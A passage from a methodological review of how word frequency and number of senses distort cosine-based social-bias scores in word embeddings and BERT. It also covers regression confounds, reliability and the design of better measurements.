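To find out why frequency lowers cosines, the team took ten Wikipedia sentences for each of 39,621 words and computed the radius of the smallest sphere containing each word's ten vectors. The radius had a correlation of 0.62 with log frequency. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so increasing a sphere's radius by 1% multiplies its volume by about 2,084.

The team explains in two dimensions how a larger region could lower cosines:

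1. Draw a circle around the vectors of a word x, and let the direction of another word w just touch its edge.
2. Scale every vector in the circle to length 1. The vectors now lie on an arc of angle 2 arcsin(r/D), where r is the circle's radius and D is the distance of its centre from the origin.
3. If r grows while w still touches the edge, the arc gets wider, and a smaller share of the vectors lies close to w.

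Suppose D is 10 and people consider x and w similar when the angle between their vectors is below 20 degrees. With a radius of 5, the arc covers 60 degrees. If the vectors are evenly spread along it, a third of them count as similar to w. With a radius of 7.07, the arc covers 90 degrees and the share falls to 22%.

The team acknowledges that this argument doesn't explain why frequent words are less similar to themselves in different sentences. The argument also covers only two dimensions and relies heavily on the assumption that w stays at the edge. The radius depends partly on vector length, since doubling the length of every vector doubles the radius without changing any cosine. In a sample of 10,000 words, average vector length had a correlation of 0.68 with log frequency, so part of the link between frequency and radius may come from length alone.

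Frequency and number of senses explain much of the same variance in the radius. Among 1,253 words from WiC, frequency alone explained 48% of the variance, number of senses alone explained 45%, and the two together explained 58%. Frequency uniquely explained 13.5 percentage points and number of senses 10.6 (calculated from unrounded figures). Either variable could account for the remaining 34.2 points, which are more than half of the total.

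Testing more words wouldn't settle how to divide the variation that frequency and number of senses both explain, because each can increase the other. The regression does show that each variable, as measured, explains some variation that the other doesn't. But WordNet synset counts are an imperfect measure of ambiguity, so some of what frequency alone seems to explain could be due to ambiguity that WordNet misses.

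### The error has the opposite direction

Pairs of frequent words tend to have cosines that are too high in static embeddings, as the shuffled corpora showed, but in BERT their cosines are too low compared with human judgements. A correction that reduces the similarity of frequent words could therefore help with GloVe but worsen the error in BERT.

Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023), in *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting*, designed a correction for BERT's low cosine similarities between frequent words. They averaged each word's vectors and found that more frequent words had longer averages, with a correlation of 0.38 for most words and 0.17 for grammatical words such as "the". Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by their lengths, so they suspected that the longer vectors were making the similarity too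 small. That can happen only if the dot product grows more slowly than the product of the lengths.

Their correction multiplies each vector's length by a factor that shrinks as word frequency rises, with its settings fitted to WiC. Cosine similarity falls with frequency, and the correction reduced this decline by 52% for pairs with the same meaning and by 57% for pairs with different meanings. On new pairs, the method recognized 84% of those with the same meaning, up from 75%, but 61% of the pairs it labelled as the same were correct, down from 64%. A lower cutoff for labelling pairs as the same might therefore achieve part of the gain.

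The factor could also change bias scores. With one seed on each side, the target's factor scales both cosines equally, so it can change the size of a score but not its sign. But the factors for "he" and "she" differ, which can reverse the sign of a score near zero. Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues call for research on this effect but didn't measure it.

Even the relation between word frequency and vector length in BERT is unsettled. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) cites one study in which length fell as frequency rose, contrary to the two results above. Differences in which layer researchers use and whether they average the vectors before measuring length may partly explain the disagreement.

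Averaging also makes it harder to apply the Stanford findings to bias tests. If each vector has length 1, the cosine between a word's average vector and a target equals the mean cosine between the word's individual vectors and the target, divided by the length of the average vector. In a hypothetical example, a rare seed word has a mean cosine of 0.45 and an average vector of length 0.9. A common seed word, whose vectors vary more, has a mean cosine of 0.40 and an average vector of length 0.8. After averaging, both have a cosine of 0.50 with the target. A frequency effect found in vectors from single sentences can therefore shrink, disappear or reverse in the averaged vectors that many bias tests use.

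### Do words with more senses have more varied vectors?

Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021), in *Let's Play Mono-Poly*, compared 418 words that have one WordNet sense with 418 that have several. They chose ten sentences for each word from a corpus labeled by sense. For the words with several senses, they made three sets of sentences: one that covered as many senses as possible, one chosen at random, and one limited to a single sense.

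Garí Soler and Apidianaki found that ambiguous words had lower self-similarity than unambiguous ones in every layer of BERT. Self-similarity was lowest when the sentences covered many senses, but it was still lower than for unambiguous words when every sentence used the same sense. They concluded that BERT's vectors reflect a word's ambiguity even then. If so, selecting only sentences about children wouldn't make "minor" behave like an unambiguous word.

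Frequency could also explain the result, because their ambiguous words were much more common than the unambiguous ones. When they balanced frequency, words with more senses still had lower self-similarity, but that analysis used the randomly chosen sentences, which mix senses, rather than the single-sense sets. In the Stanford regression, which controlled for frequency, sense count had no clear effect when the meaning was the same. The evidence that unused senses affect a word's vectors is therefore weak.

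The overlap also appeared when Garí Soler and Apidianaki tried to predict whether a word had one sense or several. A classifier using BERT's cosines was right for 79% of the 126 test words, and one using only log frequency was right for 77%, a difference of two or three words. BERT had a clearer advantage in sorting words into four levels of ambiguity, with 49% correct against 41%.

Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Lost in Context?*, studied single senses in seven models. The similarity between uses of a word in the same sense, relative to the similarity between random words, fell sharply once the word had six or more senses. They didn't control for frequency in this comparison, and they note that the fine distinctions between senses of a word like "take", which has 58 in their data, are easy to confuse. They also found that words near the start of a sentence had unusually similar vectors in every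 model except XLNet and GPT-2. Bias tests often use templates such as "Black people are friendly", so the identity word's position in the template can affect its cosines too.

*A New Formulation of Zipf's Meaning-Frequency Law through Contextual Diversity* (Nagata and Tanaka-Ishii, 2025) measures the spread of a word's vectors from their directions alone, so their lengths have no effect. It scales each vector to length 1 and averages them, and a shorter average means the directions vary more. In American English texts from the 2000s, the spread in the largest BERT model grew with frequency to the power 0.056, so a word 100 times as common had about 29% more spread.

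When Nagata and Tanaka-Ishii shuffled the words of the corpus, the relation disappeared, and among words with fewer than about 10,000 occurrences, spread tended to fall as frequency rose. So frequency in the text being measured isn't enough to create the pattern. But their BERT model had already learned from ordinary text, so their experiment doesn't test how frequency during training affects the vectors. The Buenos Aires experiments do, because they retrained the embeddings.

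Spread correlated with WordNet sense counts at 0.42 and 0.47 in the two largest BERT models, but at −0.05 in the smallest. Among models that predict the next word, spread increased with frequency in a GPT-2 model with 1.6 billion parameters but not in one with 345 million. A result from one contextual model may therefore not apply to a larger version of it.

Words with very different numbers of senses can have similar spreads. *Accurate and Efficient Statistical Testing for Word Semantic Breadth* (Ehara, 2026) gives an example in which "articulate" has seven senses and "mark" has 30, but their spreads are nearly equal. "Debtor", an identity word with one sense, has about a sixth of their spread.

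Ehara also shows that a common way of testing such differences is unreliable. A permutation test pools two words' vectors and reassigns them at random to two groups. If the two words' vectors point in different directions, each group mixes both directions and looks too spread out. Reflecting one word's vectors so that the two averages line up removes this error. In one comparison of 300 word pairs, this correction reduced the number of significant differences from 12 to eight. Both tests flagged five pairs with different WordNet sense counts, so the correction removed only pairs with equal counts, though the numbers are very small.

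These studies measure spread, which has no direction, so none of them shows that ambiguity makes an identity word look more male, more Black or more unpleasant.

### Larger language models

Most of this evidence comes from BERT and GPT-2, which are small and old by current standards. Recent work shows that frequency still affects some vectors in language models. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) examined OLMo-1B, which has about a billion parameters. Such models use one table of vectors to read tokens and another to predict them, or a single "tied" table for both. After 10,000 training steps, vector length in the prediction table and the tied table rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then fell. Skip-gram vectors had a similar pattern but peaked at a much lower frequency. In the separate reading table, lengths had hardly changed from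 their starting values. At this early stage of training, a researcher could therefore find or miss a frequency effect depending on which table the vectors came from.

The pattern differs again in models built to represent whole sentences. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025) extracted a fixed vector for each word from such a model and found that frequent words had shorter vectors. The correlation between vector length and frequency rank (higher for rarer words) was 0.39 at first and 0.49 after two further processing steps. This may be useful because it reduces the influence of words like "the" on a sentence's vector. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) compares the distances between vectors with differences in word frequency during training, but only for the 1,000 most common words, which leaves out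 unusual names and most role nouns.

Word frequency also affects language models' answers. In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025), models judged whether one sentence follows from another. They relied on a pattern in word frequencies and were right more often when the sentences fitted it. These results concern the models' answers, not their vectors, so they can't show whether frequency distorts cosine-based bias scores.

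Recent bias research has concentrated on other problems. *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (2026) traces its approach to WEAT and discusses anisotropy, the tendency of all vectors to point in similar directions, as the main geometric distortion. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) describes an earlier proposal to score the identity word's vector instead of the whole sentence's, so that the other words don't hide the bias. Neither correcting for anisotropy nor scoring the identity word alone removes frequency differences between identity words or between seeds.

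Other researchers have stopped using vectors. For *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), the researchers asked models to assign positive and negative words to "cisgender" or "transgender". The bias score is

(share of negative words among those assigned to "transgender") + (share of positive words among those assigned to "cisgender") − 1.

Most scores were above zero, so the models tended to pair negative words with "transgender". The formula cancels out a general preference for the more common label. If a model assigns 12 of 15 positive words and 12 of 15 negative words to "transgender" only because that label is more common, both shares are 0.5 and the score is zero. But if a model tends to pair common labels with positive words, the score will still reflect frequency. "Cisgender" is almost certainly the rarer label in most text, so that tendency would push the score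 below zero and can't easily explain the scores above zero.

Whether frequency and sense effects persist for identity words is mostly untested in large language models. Wolfe and Caliskan studied first names in only four earlier models and did not examine the number of senses. Most developers don't release their training text, so researchers can't count how often a word appears in it. OLMo's developers do release theirs, so researchers could count exactly how often the 57 identities that Joseph and Morgan surveyed appear.

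## What can a regression or additive model show about a confound?

Exact word counts would improve a regression of bias scores on frequency, but the regression still couldn't show whether the variation it finds among otherwise similar words is a distortion, a real social pattern or a by-product of the controls. To tell which, the researcher has to know or assume what causes what.

### The omitted-variable formula

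Let a word's bias score depend on its social meaning (how texts portray the group) and on its frequency:

score = b × meaning + c × frequency + error.

All the variables are standardized, and r is the correlation between meaning and frequency. A researcher who leaves frequency out and regresses the score on meaning alone will on average get a coefficient of

b + c × r.

The extra part, c × r, is the *omitted-variable bias*, which is the effect of the missing variable multiplied by its correlation with the included one.

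In a gender score where positive values mean a male lean, meaning might have an effect of b = 0.5 and frequency an effect of c = 0.3, with a correlation of r = 0.6 between them. A regression that omits frequency would then give meaning a coefficient of 0.68 instead of 0.5. If frequency lowered scores instead (c = −0.3), the coefficient would be 0.32. It would stay at 0.5 if frequency had no effect on the score or no correlation with meaning.

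By the same formula with the roles reversed, a regression on frequency alone gives c + b × r = 0.6, twice the true effect of frequency. A trend in scores from rare to common words therefore doesn't measure how much frequency distorts the scores.

With both variables in the regression, the coefficient on meaning is

(0.68 − 0.6 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.32 / 0.64 = 0.5,

which is correct. The numerator starts from the correlation between score and meaning. It then subtracts the product of frequency's correlations with meaning and with the score, which both happen to be 0.6 here.

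### Three roles for frequency

Adding a control can also make an estimate worse. In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022) show how to decide whether to include a control by drawing an arrow from each cause to its effects. A control is good if it blocks a path that creates a misleading association, but bad if it blocks part of the effect under study or opens a new misleading path.

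Frequency can confound the relationship between a word's meaning and its bias score. Newspapers write a lot about politics, so "senator" is a common word, and the same articles may portray senators as male. The topic influences both meaning and frequency, and frequency then shifts the score during training. Controlling for frequency blocks this path and gives the right coefficient for meaning, even if frequency doesn't influence meaning itself.

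Frequency can also be a consequence of how writers treat a group. Suppose that each standard deviation of social exclusion makes a group's label 0.6 standard deviations rarer, and that each standard deviation of rarity makes the score 0.5 standard deviations more negative. If exclusion affects the score only through frequency, each standard deviation of exclusion lowers the score by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 standard deviations, but its coefficient is zero in a regression that controls for frequency. The coefficient would also shrink if frequency were a confound, so the shrinking coefficients in van Loon and colleagues' regional data don't prove an artefact. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* explains that whether a variable is a confound depends on the research question and can't be determined from the data.

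Frequency can be a *collider*, a variable with several causes. A label may be common because the group it names is powerful or because the word has other meanings. Among labels of equal frequency, those for less powerful groups will tend to have more extra senses, because something other than power has to account for their frequency. If extra senses also affect the score, power will appear to be related to the score even if it has no effect.

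For example, let power and number of senses each raise frequency by 0.5, let senses raise the score by 0.4, and let neither power nor frequency affect the score. Without a control, the coefficient on power is correctly zero. With frequency in the regression, it is

−(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.5²) = −0.13.

Cinelli and colleagues give a medical example of the same problem. Infants of smokers have a higher risk of death overall, but among infants with low birth weight, those of smokers have a lower risk. Smoking is one cause of low birth weight, so when a non-smoker's infant is underweight, the cause must be something else, such as malnutrition, which may be more dangerous.

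Choosing words by frequency can have the same effect as controlling for frequency. Joseph and Morgan kept only common identities, and a label could be common because the group is prominent or because the word has other uses.

In the most realistic case, frequency combines these roles, since it may shift the score while also being a common result of topic and number of senses. Cinelli and colleagues describe a structure like this as "Damned if you do, damned if you don't." Suppose meaning has a correlation of 0.4 with frequency because both depend on topic, while number of senses raises frequency by 0.6 and the score by 0.5. Controlling for frequency then biases the coefficient on meaning by −0.14. Leaving frequency out biases it by 0.4 times the effect of frequency on the score. Controlling for frequency therefore increases the size of the bias if that effect is 0.2 (+0.08 without the control)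 but reduces it if the effect is 0.5 (+0.20 without the control).

An accurate measure of senses would solve this, because adding it to the regression blocks the path that the frequency control opens. Without one, Cinelli and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to change the conclusion. A missing variable with an effect of 0.5 on the score and a correlation of 0.4 with the predictor could account for an entire coefficient of 0.2, according to the omitted-variable formula.

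A single regression also can't give the total effect of every predictor. If having more senses makes a word more frequent, frequency mediates the effect of senses, and the number of senses confounds the effect of frequency. Suppose each extra sense raises the bias score by 0.1 directly and raises frequency by 0.5 units, and each unit of frequency raises the score by 0.4. The total effect of an extra sense is then 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. A regression with both predictors gives the right coefficient for frequency, 0.4, but gives only the direct effect, 0.1, for senses.

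### An imperfect control leaves part of the confound

Researchers rarely know a word's true frequency in the training text. Controlling for a noisy measure of it removes only part of the confound.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, both of which rise on hot days. In 120 simulated days, the correlation between sales and deaths was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02. But when they controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt, the correlation was still 0.33 and statistically significant. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, the correlation remained significant after controlling for ratings in 92% of the repetitions.

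A bias score can behave in the same way. Suppose a score measures only word frequency, and social meaning correlates at 0.6 with true frequency. The researcher's frequency measure has a *reliability* of 0.7, meaning that 70% of its variance reflects true frequency and the rest is random error.

1. The measure's correlation with the score is √0.7 = 0.84.
2. Its correlation with social meaning is 0.6 × 0.84 = 0.50.
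3. The coefficient on social meaning is (0.60 − 0.50 × 0.84) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0.18 / 0.75 = 0.24.

Social meaning has no effect on this score, but the regression gives it a sizeable coefficient. The table repeats the calculation for other reliabilities.

| Reliability of measured frequency | Coefficient on social meaning (true value 0) | Coefficient on measured frequency (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
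| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.55 |

More words make the problem worse. At a reliability of 0.7, the false coefficient is about three standard errors from zero with 56 words and about 13 with 1,000. Westfall and Yarkoni found the same pattern in general. With 30,000 observations, a test that should give 5% false positives gives 25%, even when the true correlations are just 0.2 and reliability is a decent 0.8. They add that Bayesian models have the same problem unless the models account for measurement error.

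General word lists such as wordfreq, which Joseph and Morgan used, are noisy measures of word frequency in a particular training text. A researcher who has that text can estimate a list's reliability by comparing its counts with those from the text. But the errors may not be random. A general list probably underestimates how common "senator" is in news, and may do the same for other political words. If so, the errors correlate with social meaning, and the false coefficient could be larger or smaller than in the table.

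Synset counts probably measure ambiguity even less accurately, because they ignore what a word's other senses are and how common they are. The coefficient for frequency can then include part of the effect of ambiguity. Suppose a score depends only on ambiguity, frequency has a correlation of 0.5 with ambiguity, and the synset count has a reliability of 0.5. Frequency then gets a coefficient of 0.29 although it has no effect. If the errors in the count also depend on frequency, the result is harder to predict.

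A coefficient that stays the same after adding a control is more reassuring than one that falls partway. In the worked case, even the noisy measure reduced the coefficient from 0.60 to 0.24. Guilbeault and Desikan found a link between abstract and male words that hardly changed when they controlled for frequency, and it also appears within each fifth of the vocabulary by frequency. The target words' own frequency therefore probably doesn't create the link, even if the frequency measure is imperfect. Their fullest model is harder to interpret because it also controls for how pleasant and dominant words seem to readers. Those ratings may be part of a gender stereotype, so controlling for them could remove some of what the study meant to measure.

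Westfall and Yarkoni's remedy is a structural equation model, which estimates relations between the true variables instead of the measured ones. It needs either several measures of each variable or an assumed reliability. They recommend running it over a range of assumed reliabilities. In the worked case, the effect of social meaning would disappear once the researcher assumed a reliability of 0.7 for frequency.

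### Collinearity and concurvity

When two predictors are strongly correlated, few words are high on one and low on the other, so a regression can't estimate their separate effects precisely. In a regression with two predictors, this *collinearity* multiplies the standard errors by 1/√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between them. The factor is 1.25 for a correlation of 0.6 and 2.3 for 0.9.

The correlation between frequency and number of senses may reduce the precision of their estimated effects only modestly. In the Stanford study of BERT, frequency alone explained 48% of the variance, number of senses alone explained 45%, and the two together explained 58%, which implies a correlation of about 0.6 between them. A moderately larger sample can make up for the lost precision, but it can't determine how much of the shared variance is due to each.

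The counterpart of collinearity in a generalized additive model (GAM) is *concurvity*, which occurs when a smooth curve in one or more predictors can closely approximate another predictor's curve. This can happen even when the predictors have a low correlation, for example when one is a U-shaped function of the other. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) notes that neither condition implies the other in general.

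Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, show how concurvity can mislead. They simulated an outcome that depends directly on three variables. One of these, X5, was the square of X3, a variable with no direct effect, plus noise. A model with the three correct variables had a prediction error of 0.528, and replacing X5 with X3 raised the error to 0.539. The two models predict almost equally well but give different explanations. If synset count were nearly a smooth function of frequency, a GAM could attribute an effect to either one with little loss of accuracy.

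R Documentation's *GAM concurvity measures* describes three indices of concurvity in mgcv, a software package for fitting GAMs. All three run from 0 (no problem) to 1 (the curves can't be separated). The first gives the worst case and tends to be too pessimistic. The second uses the fitted curves and can be too optimistic. The third measures how far the other terms can reproduce the set of simple curves a term is built from. It avoids both faults but is harder to interpret.

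### What a GAM adds and what it misses

A generalized additive model (GAM) is useful when frequency has a curved effect. Suppose very rare and very common words both score 0.04 too high, while words in between score correctly. A straight line through these errors is flat, so a linear control removes none of the distortion, but a GAM can fit the curve and remove it. If identity words at both ends of the frequency range also differ in social meaning from those in the middle, the uncorrected distortion will look like an effect of meaning.

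A squared term is a simpler way to let the fitted curve bend once. Du and colleagues included the square of log frequency in their model of test-retest reliability. Leaving out the squared term reduced the explained variance by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for log frequency itself.

A standard GAM adds up a separate curve for each variable, so it misses *interactions*, where the effect of one variable depends on another. In the GloVe experiments in Buenos Aires, for example, unequal seed frequencies pulled frequent target words towards the more common seed and rare ones towards the rarer seed.

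Suppose unequal seeds shift frequent words by −0.03 and rare words by +0.03, while equal seeds shift neither. An additive model fitted to an equal number of words in each of the four conditions would estimate a shift of −0.015 for all frequent words and +0.015 for all rare ones. The model would therefore underestimate the shift by half where the seeds are unequal and estimate a shift that doesn't exist where they are equal. To avoid both errors, the researcher has to add an interaction term between target frequency and seed imbalance.

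Du and colleagues tested interactions among their predictors, found them small and sensibly left them out. But their outcomes were two kinds of consistency, so their finding doesn't show that interactions are small when the outcome is the level of a score.

### Fifty words are few

Flexible models need data on many words, because even predictors unrelated to the outcome explain some variance by chance. In an ordinary regression on 56 words, they explain on average 1/55 of the variance for each coefficient. Four such predictors would explain about 7% if fitted as straight lines, and about 29% if fitted as unpenalized curves with four coefficients each.

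By default, mgcv gives each smooth term up to nine coefficients, so four terms and an intercept need 37. The penalty on bending limits how freely these coefficients can vary, but it adds no information about the words. *Penalized Likelihood and Bayesian Function Selection in Regression Models* (2013) reports that mgcv can't fit a model with more coefficients than observations. When each word appears in many rows, as in Joseph and Morgan's survey, this limit doesn't prevent a model from having more coefficients than words, because mgcv counts each row as an observation.

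A *random effect* for each word is an offset that raises or lowers all of that word's values. The model assumes that these offsets follow a normal distribution. The offset accounts for whatever is peculiar to a word such as "coach", so the 17 beliefs about coaches don't count as 17 independent pieces of evidence about frequency.

Leaving out word offsets can make standard errors much too small. Suppose each word has 17 observations and 20% of the variation that the predictors leave unexplained is specific to the word. The true variance of a coefficient on a word property such as frequency is then 1 + (17 − 1) × 0.2 = 4.2 times what a model without word offsets estimates, so the standard error should be about twice as large. An effect that appears to be three standard errors from zero would be only about 1.5 from zero. Because observations of the same word are correlated, cross-validation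 (fitting a model on part of the data and testing it on the rest) should also leave out whole words. Otherwise the model can learn about "coach" from some beliefs and then predict the others.

Small samples also make null results hard to interpret. In a regression on 56 words that explains half the variance, with a correlation of 0.6 between log frequency and the other predictors, the standard error of the frequency coefficient is about 0.12. If the true coefficient is 0.2, the estimate will be significant only a little over a third of the time. A researcher would need about 160 words to detect the effect 80% of the time.

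A non-significant coefficient is evidence of a small effect only if its confidence interval excludes large ones. An interval from −0.04 to 0.02 excludes them, but one from −0.29 to 0.19 doesn't. Treating non-significance alone as evidence of a small effect is common in other fields too. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* quotes a study that ruled out most differences between patients as confounders because they weren't significantly associated with the outcome.

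It is also a mistake to conclude that frequency matters more than number of senses because only frequency is significant. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated that this reasoning can give the wrong answer more than half the time when two predictors are equally related to the outcome. The right procedure is to test the difference between the two coefficients.

### Averages over short word lists

WEAT also compares short lists of words, and it averages twice, first over the seed words and then over the target words. In *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023) argue that this averaging produces false confidence because it hides how much individual cosines vary.

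Their main evidence is a simulation with 16 target words and 16 seed words. They drew all the cosine distances at random from one normal distribution, so there was no bias to find. One sample had a WEAT effect size of 1.27, and they report that about 38% of 10,000 samples were at least as extreme. That figure can't be right for the set-up they describe. With eight target words on each side and no real difference, an effect size of 1.27 or more in either direction should occur by chance about 1% of the time. The 38% also conflicts with their own description of the sample as unusual and with the low p-value they report from WEAT's permutation test.

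The criticism is better supported by the way WEAT standardizes scores. Suppose individual cosines have a standard deviation of 0.08, as in the simulation, and the average scores of the two groups of target words differ by 0.02. With eight seed words on each side, the effect size is about 0.5. With 32, it rises to about 0.9 because averaging over more seeds reduces the variation between target words, even though the embedding's underlying bias is the same. WEAT's permutation test also reshuffles only the target words, so its p-value doesn't account for how the result might change with other pleasant and unpleasant words.

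Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak treat each cosine distance as a separate observation in a Bayesian hierarchical model. For every target word, the model estimates the average distance to four kinds of words: stereotypes of that word's group, stereotypes of other groups, neutral descriptions of people, and unrelated words. It assumes that the averages for different target words come from a common distribution, much as a random effect does. In GloVe and Google News vectors, words for a religion or race were no closer to stereotypes of their own group than to stereotypes of other groups.

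Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak conclude that with such short lists there are usually no strong reasons to claim systematic bias, but their wide intervals don't rule it out. Their model has no term for frequency, and the list of unrelated words ranges from common words like "two" to rare ones like "smurfing". Frequency could therefore partly explain a difference between that list and the stereotypes. A Bayesian model can describe uncertainty better than a single effect size does, but it still needs the right controls.

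### A specification for identity words

A researcher could estimate these effects for gender with the 287 occupations that Bolukbasi and colleagues surveyed, which is more than the 160 or so words in the calculation above. The outcome should be the raw difference in cosines for each combination of target word, seed pair and embedding, not a standardized effect size. A researcher who trains the embeddings can get exact counts from the training text.

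The model could be

score = b₀ + b₁ belief + b₂ share + b₃ (belief × share) + b₄ log frequency + b₅ (log frequency)² + b₆ imbalance + b₇ (log frequency × imbalance) + embedding + word offset + seed-pair offset + error.

- *Belief* is the average survey rating of the occupation. It stands in for social meaning.
- *Share* is the proportion of a word's uses that name a person, estimated by reading about 100 sentences per word. It replaces the synset count. The product of belief and share is in the model because other senses dilute the identity sense, so belief should matter less for words with a low share.
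- *Frequency* is the word's count in the training text.
- *Imbalance* is the difference in log frequency between the male and female seed words. Its product with log frequency represents the pattern found in GloVe.

The word offset accounts for repeated scores of the same occupation, and the seed-pair offset accounts for repeated use of the same pair, such as "he" and "she". The slope for log frequency should also vary between seed pairs, because only differences between pairs provide information about b₇. With two or three embeddings, indicator variables are better than random effects, because there are too few groups to estimate how much embeddings vary in general. If frequency affects GloVe and SGNS scores differently, the researcher should fit them separately.

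Several checks should follow:

1. Plot the residuals against each predictor and replace the squared term with a smooth curve to see whether the conclusion changes. Wood, in *Checking & Selecting GAMs*, advises checking that a curve's maximum flexibility isn't too low, because the software's defaults are essentially arbitrary. Joseph and Morgan's curves, most of which were close to their apparent maximum of 4, needed this check. The concurvity indices show whether the model can separate the curves.
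2. Leave out one word at a time and refit the model, to find out whether a few unusual occupations produce the result.
3. Refit the model with assumed reliabilities from 0.5 to 1 for belief and share. Even with exact counts for frequency, survey error or misread sentences could create a false frequency effect. The respondents' disagreement and a second reader's labels would help to narrow the range.
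4. Remove the controls one at a time and report how the other coefficients change.

Researchers should include the causal diagram behind the model and state which coefficients represent total effects. For frequency, the most useful result is the predicted difference in raw score between a word with 1,000 occurrences and one with 100,000, with its confidence interval, for equal and unequal seeds. Researchers should decide in advance how large a difference would matter. A reasonable threshold is the typical gap in score between two occupations that survey respondents clearly rank differently. If the whole interval is closer to zero than the threshold, frequency has a negligible effect on these scores. If the interval includes both zero and differences beyond the threshold, the study is inconclusive about whether frequency matters.

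## Which measurement designs reduce these effects?

A regression can adjust only for distortions that the researcher has measured well. It is often safer to choose words and text that limit the effects of frequency and extra senses. Balancing the seed words is the easiest improvement, and counting neighbouring words directly in the text removes the need for an embedding. However, researchers have tested few of these designs on identity words, and most of the published gains are on similarity benchmarks, which don't show whether bias scores improve.

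### Matching words on frequency

Valentini, Sosa and colleagues suggest building the two seed lists from words with similar average frequencies. The table applies this to the 16 standard gender seeds, using Wikipedia counts from Valentini, Rosati and colleagues. The averages are geometric means because frequency effects depend more on ratios than on differences.

| Seed pairs kept | Average female count | Average male count | Male ÷ female |
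|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 280,000 | 867,000 | 3.1 |
| All except pronouns | 219,000 | 275,000 | 1.3 |
| girl/boy, female/male, sister/brother | 193,000 | 187,000 | 0.97 |

The last row is balanced only on average. "Female" is 1.6 times as common as "male", and "brother" is 1.6 times as common as "sister", so the gaps cancel only if they shift scores by equal amounts. With three pairs instead of eight, each seed's peculiarities also matter more. For example, "sister" can mean a nun or, in Britain, a senior nurse, so it is a poor seed for scoring "nurse".

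Matching the target words by frequency also helps. If unequal seeds lower the score of every frequent word by 0.03, the shift cancels when a researcher compares two equally frequent occupations. Suppose three Black names occur 900, 4,000 and 20,000 times, and three white names occur 3,800, 21,000 and 90,000 times. The researcher would pair the names that occur 4,000 and 3,800 times, pair those that occur 20,000 and 21,000 times, and drop the other two. But the remaining names are less typical of their groups. A Black name that is unusually common in the text may be common because of one celebrity.

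No study appears to have checked whether matched lists make the scores of identity words more accurate.

### Baselines from shuffled text

A shuffled corpus shows what score each word gets when its contexts carry no meaning. Subtracting this score from the word's score in real text removes the effect of frequency only if that effect is equally strong in both. In the Buenos Aires experiments, frequency separated the vectors more clearly after shuffling. Suppose frequency contributes −0.02 to a word's score in real text and −0.05 in shuffled text. A word with no stereotype would then get a corrected score of +0.03, a bias in the opposite direction created by the correction itself.

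Shuffled text is more useful for testing a design in advance. If the chosen seeds give scores near zero on it at every target frequency, their own frequencies are unlikely to cause much trouble. Training on each shuffled copy of Wikipedia would take about 50 hours on a four-core desktop, where GloVe needed about 30 minutes per iteration, with the 100 iterations that Valentini, Rosati and colleagues used. The test is impossible for ready-made embeddings whose training text is private.

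A baseline that takes less computation is the average score, in the real embedding, of other words with about the same frequency. Subtracting it removes the general trend in scores from rare to common words, whether that trend is an artefact or a real pattern in the text.

### Resampling sentences

A researcher can change the corpus to make the seed words equally common, instead of choosing seeds that already are. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues propose duplicating randomly chosen documents before training. On Wikipedia, each sentence with "she" would have to appear about 3.4 times on average for "she" to be as frequent as "he". Deleting sentences with "he" instead would discard about 70% of them.

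Duplication preserves the direct associations if few sentences contain both pronouns. When every sentence with "she" appears three times, "nurse" occurs near "she" three times as often, but so does every other neighbour of "she", and the share that is "nurse" stays the same. However, duplication also changes the target words' own frequencies. "Actress" becomes more common relative to "wrestler", which ties frequency more closely to gender among the targets. Balancing several seeds at once is also difficult because "she" and "her" often appear in the same sentences.

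Even a modest change in frequency can affect a seed pair. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, retrained GloVe after doubling the sentences that contained "boy". The difference vector between "boy" and "girl" changed in length by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman". Its direction also changed more than that of other pairs.

These experiments show that seed counts affect the embedding, but not that a balanced corpus gives better scores. The Buenos Aires team could have tested this by correlating the scores from each resampled corpus with the human gender ratings in the Glasgow Norms.

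### Removing frequency from the vectors

Gong and colleagues try to keep frequency out of the vectors during training. Alongside the embedding, they train a second program, called a discriminator, to guess from a word's vector whether the word is common or rare. The embedding minimizes

(ordinary training loss) − 0.1 × (discriminator's loss),

so training favours vectors that do their usual job but leave the discriminator guessing badly. With skip-gram, the correlation with human similarity ratings (multiplied by 100) rose from 66.7 to 69.4 on WordSim-353 and from 52.7 to 58.1 on a set of rare words. Gong and colleagues also report gains in translation and text classification, but they didn't test bias scores. *Unsupervised Sentence Representation Learning with Frequency-induced Adversarial Tuning and Incomplete Sentence Filtering* (2023) applies the same idea to pretrained language models.

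The method may do little for gender scores. It counts the most frequent 20% of the vocabulary as common. In the Wikipedia vocabulary of the shuffling study, the cutoff would lie between 1,000 and 3,200 occurrences. All 16 gender seeds are above it, even "hers", which occurs 5,706 times, so the training objective does nothing to remove the frequency difference between "he" and "she" from their vectors. First names fall on both sides of the cutoff, but if Black names are rarer in the text, removing information about rarity from the vectors may also require removing part of what distinguishes Black names from white ones.

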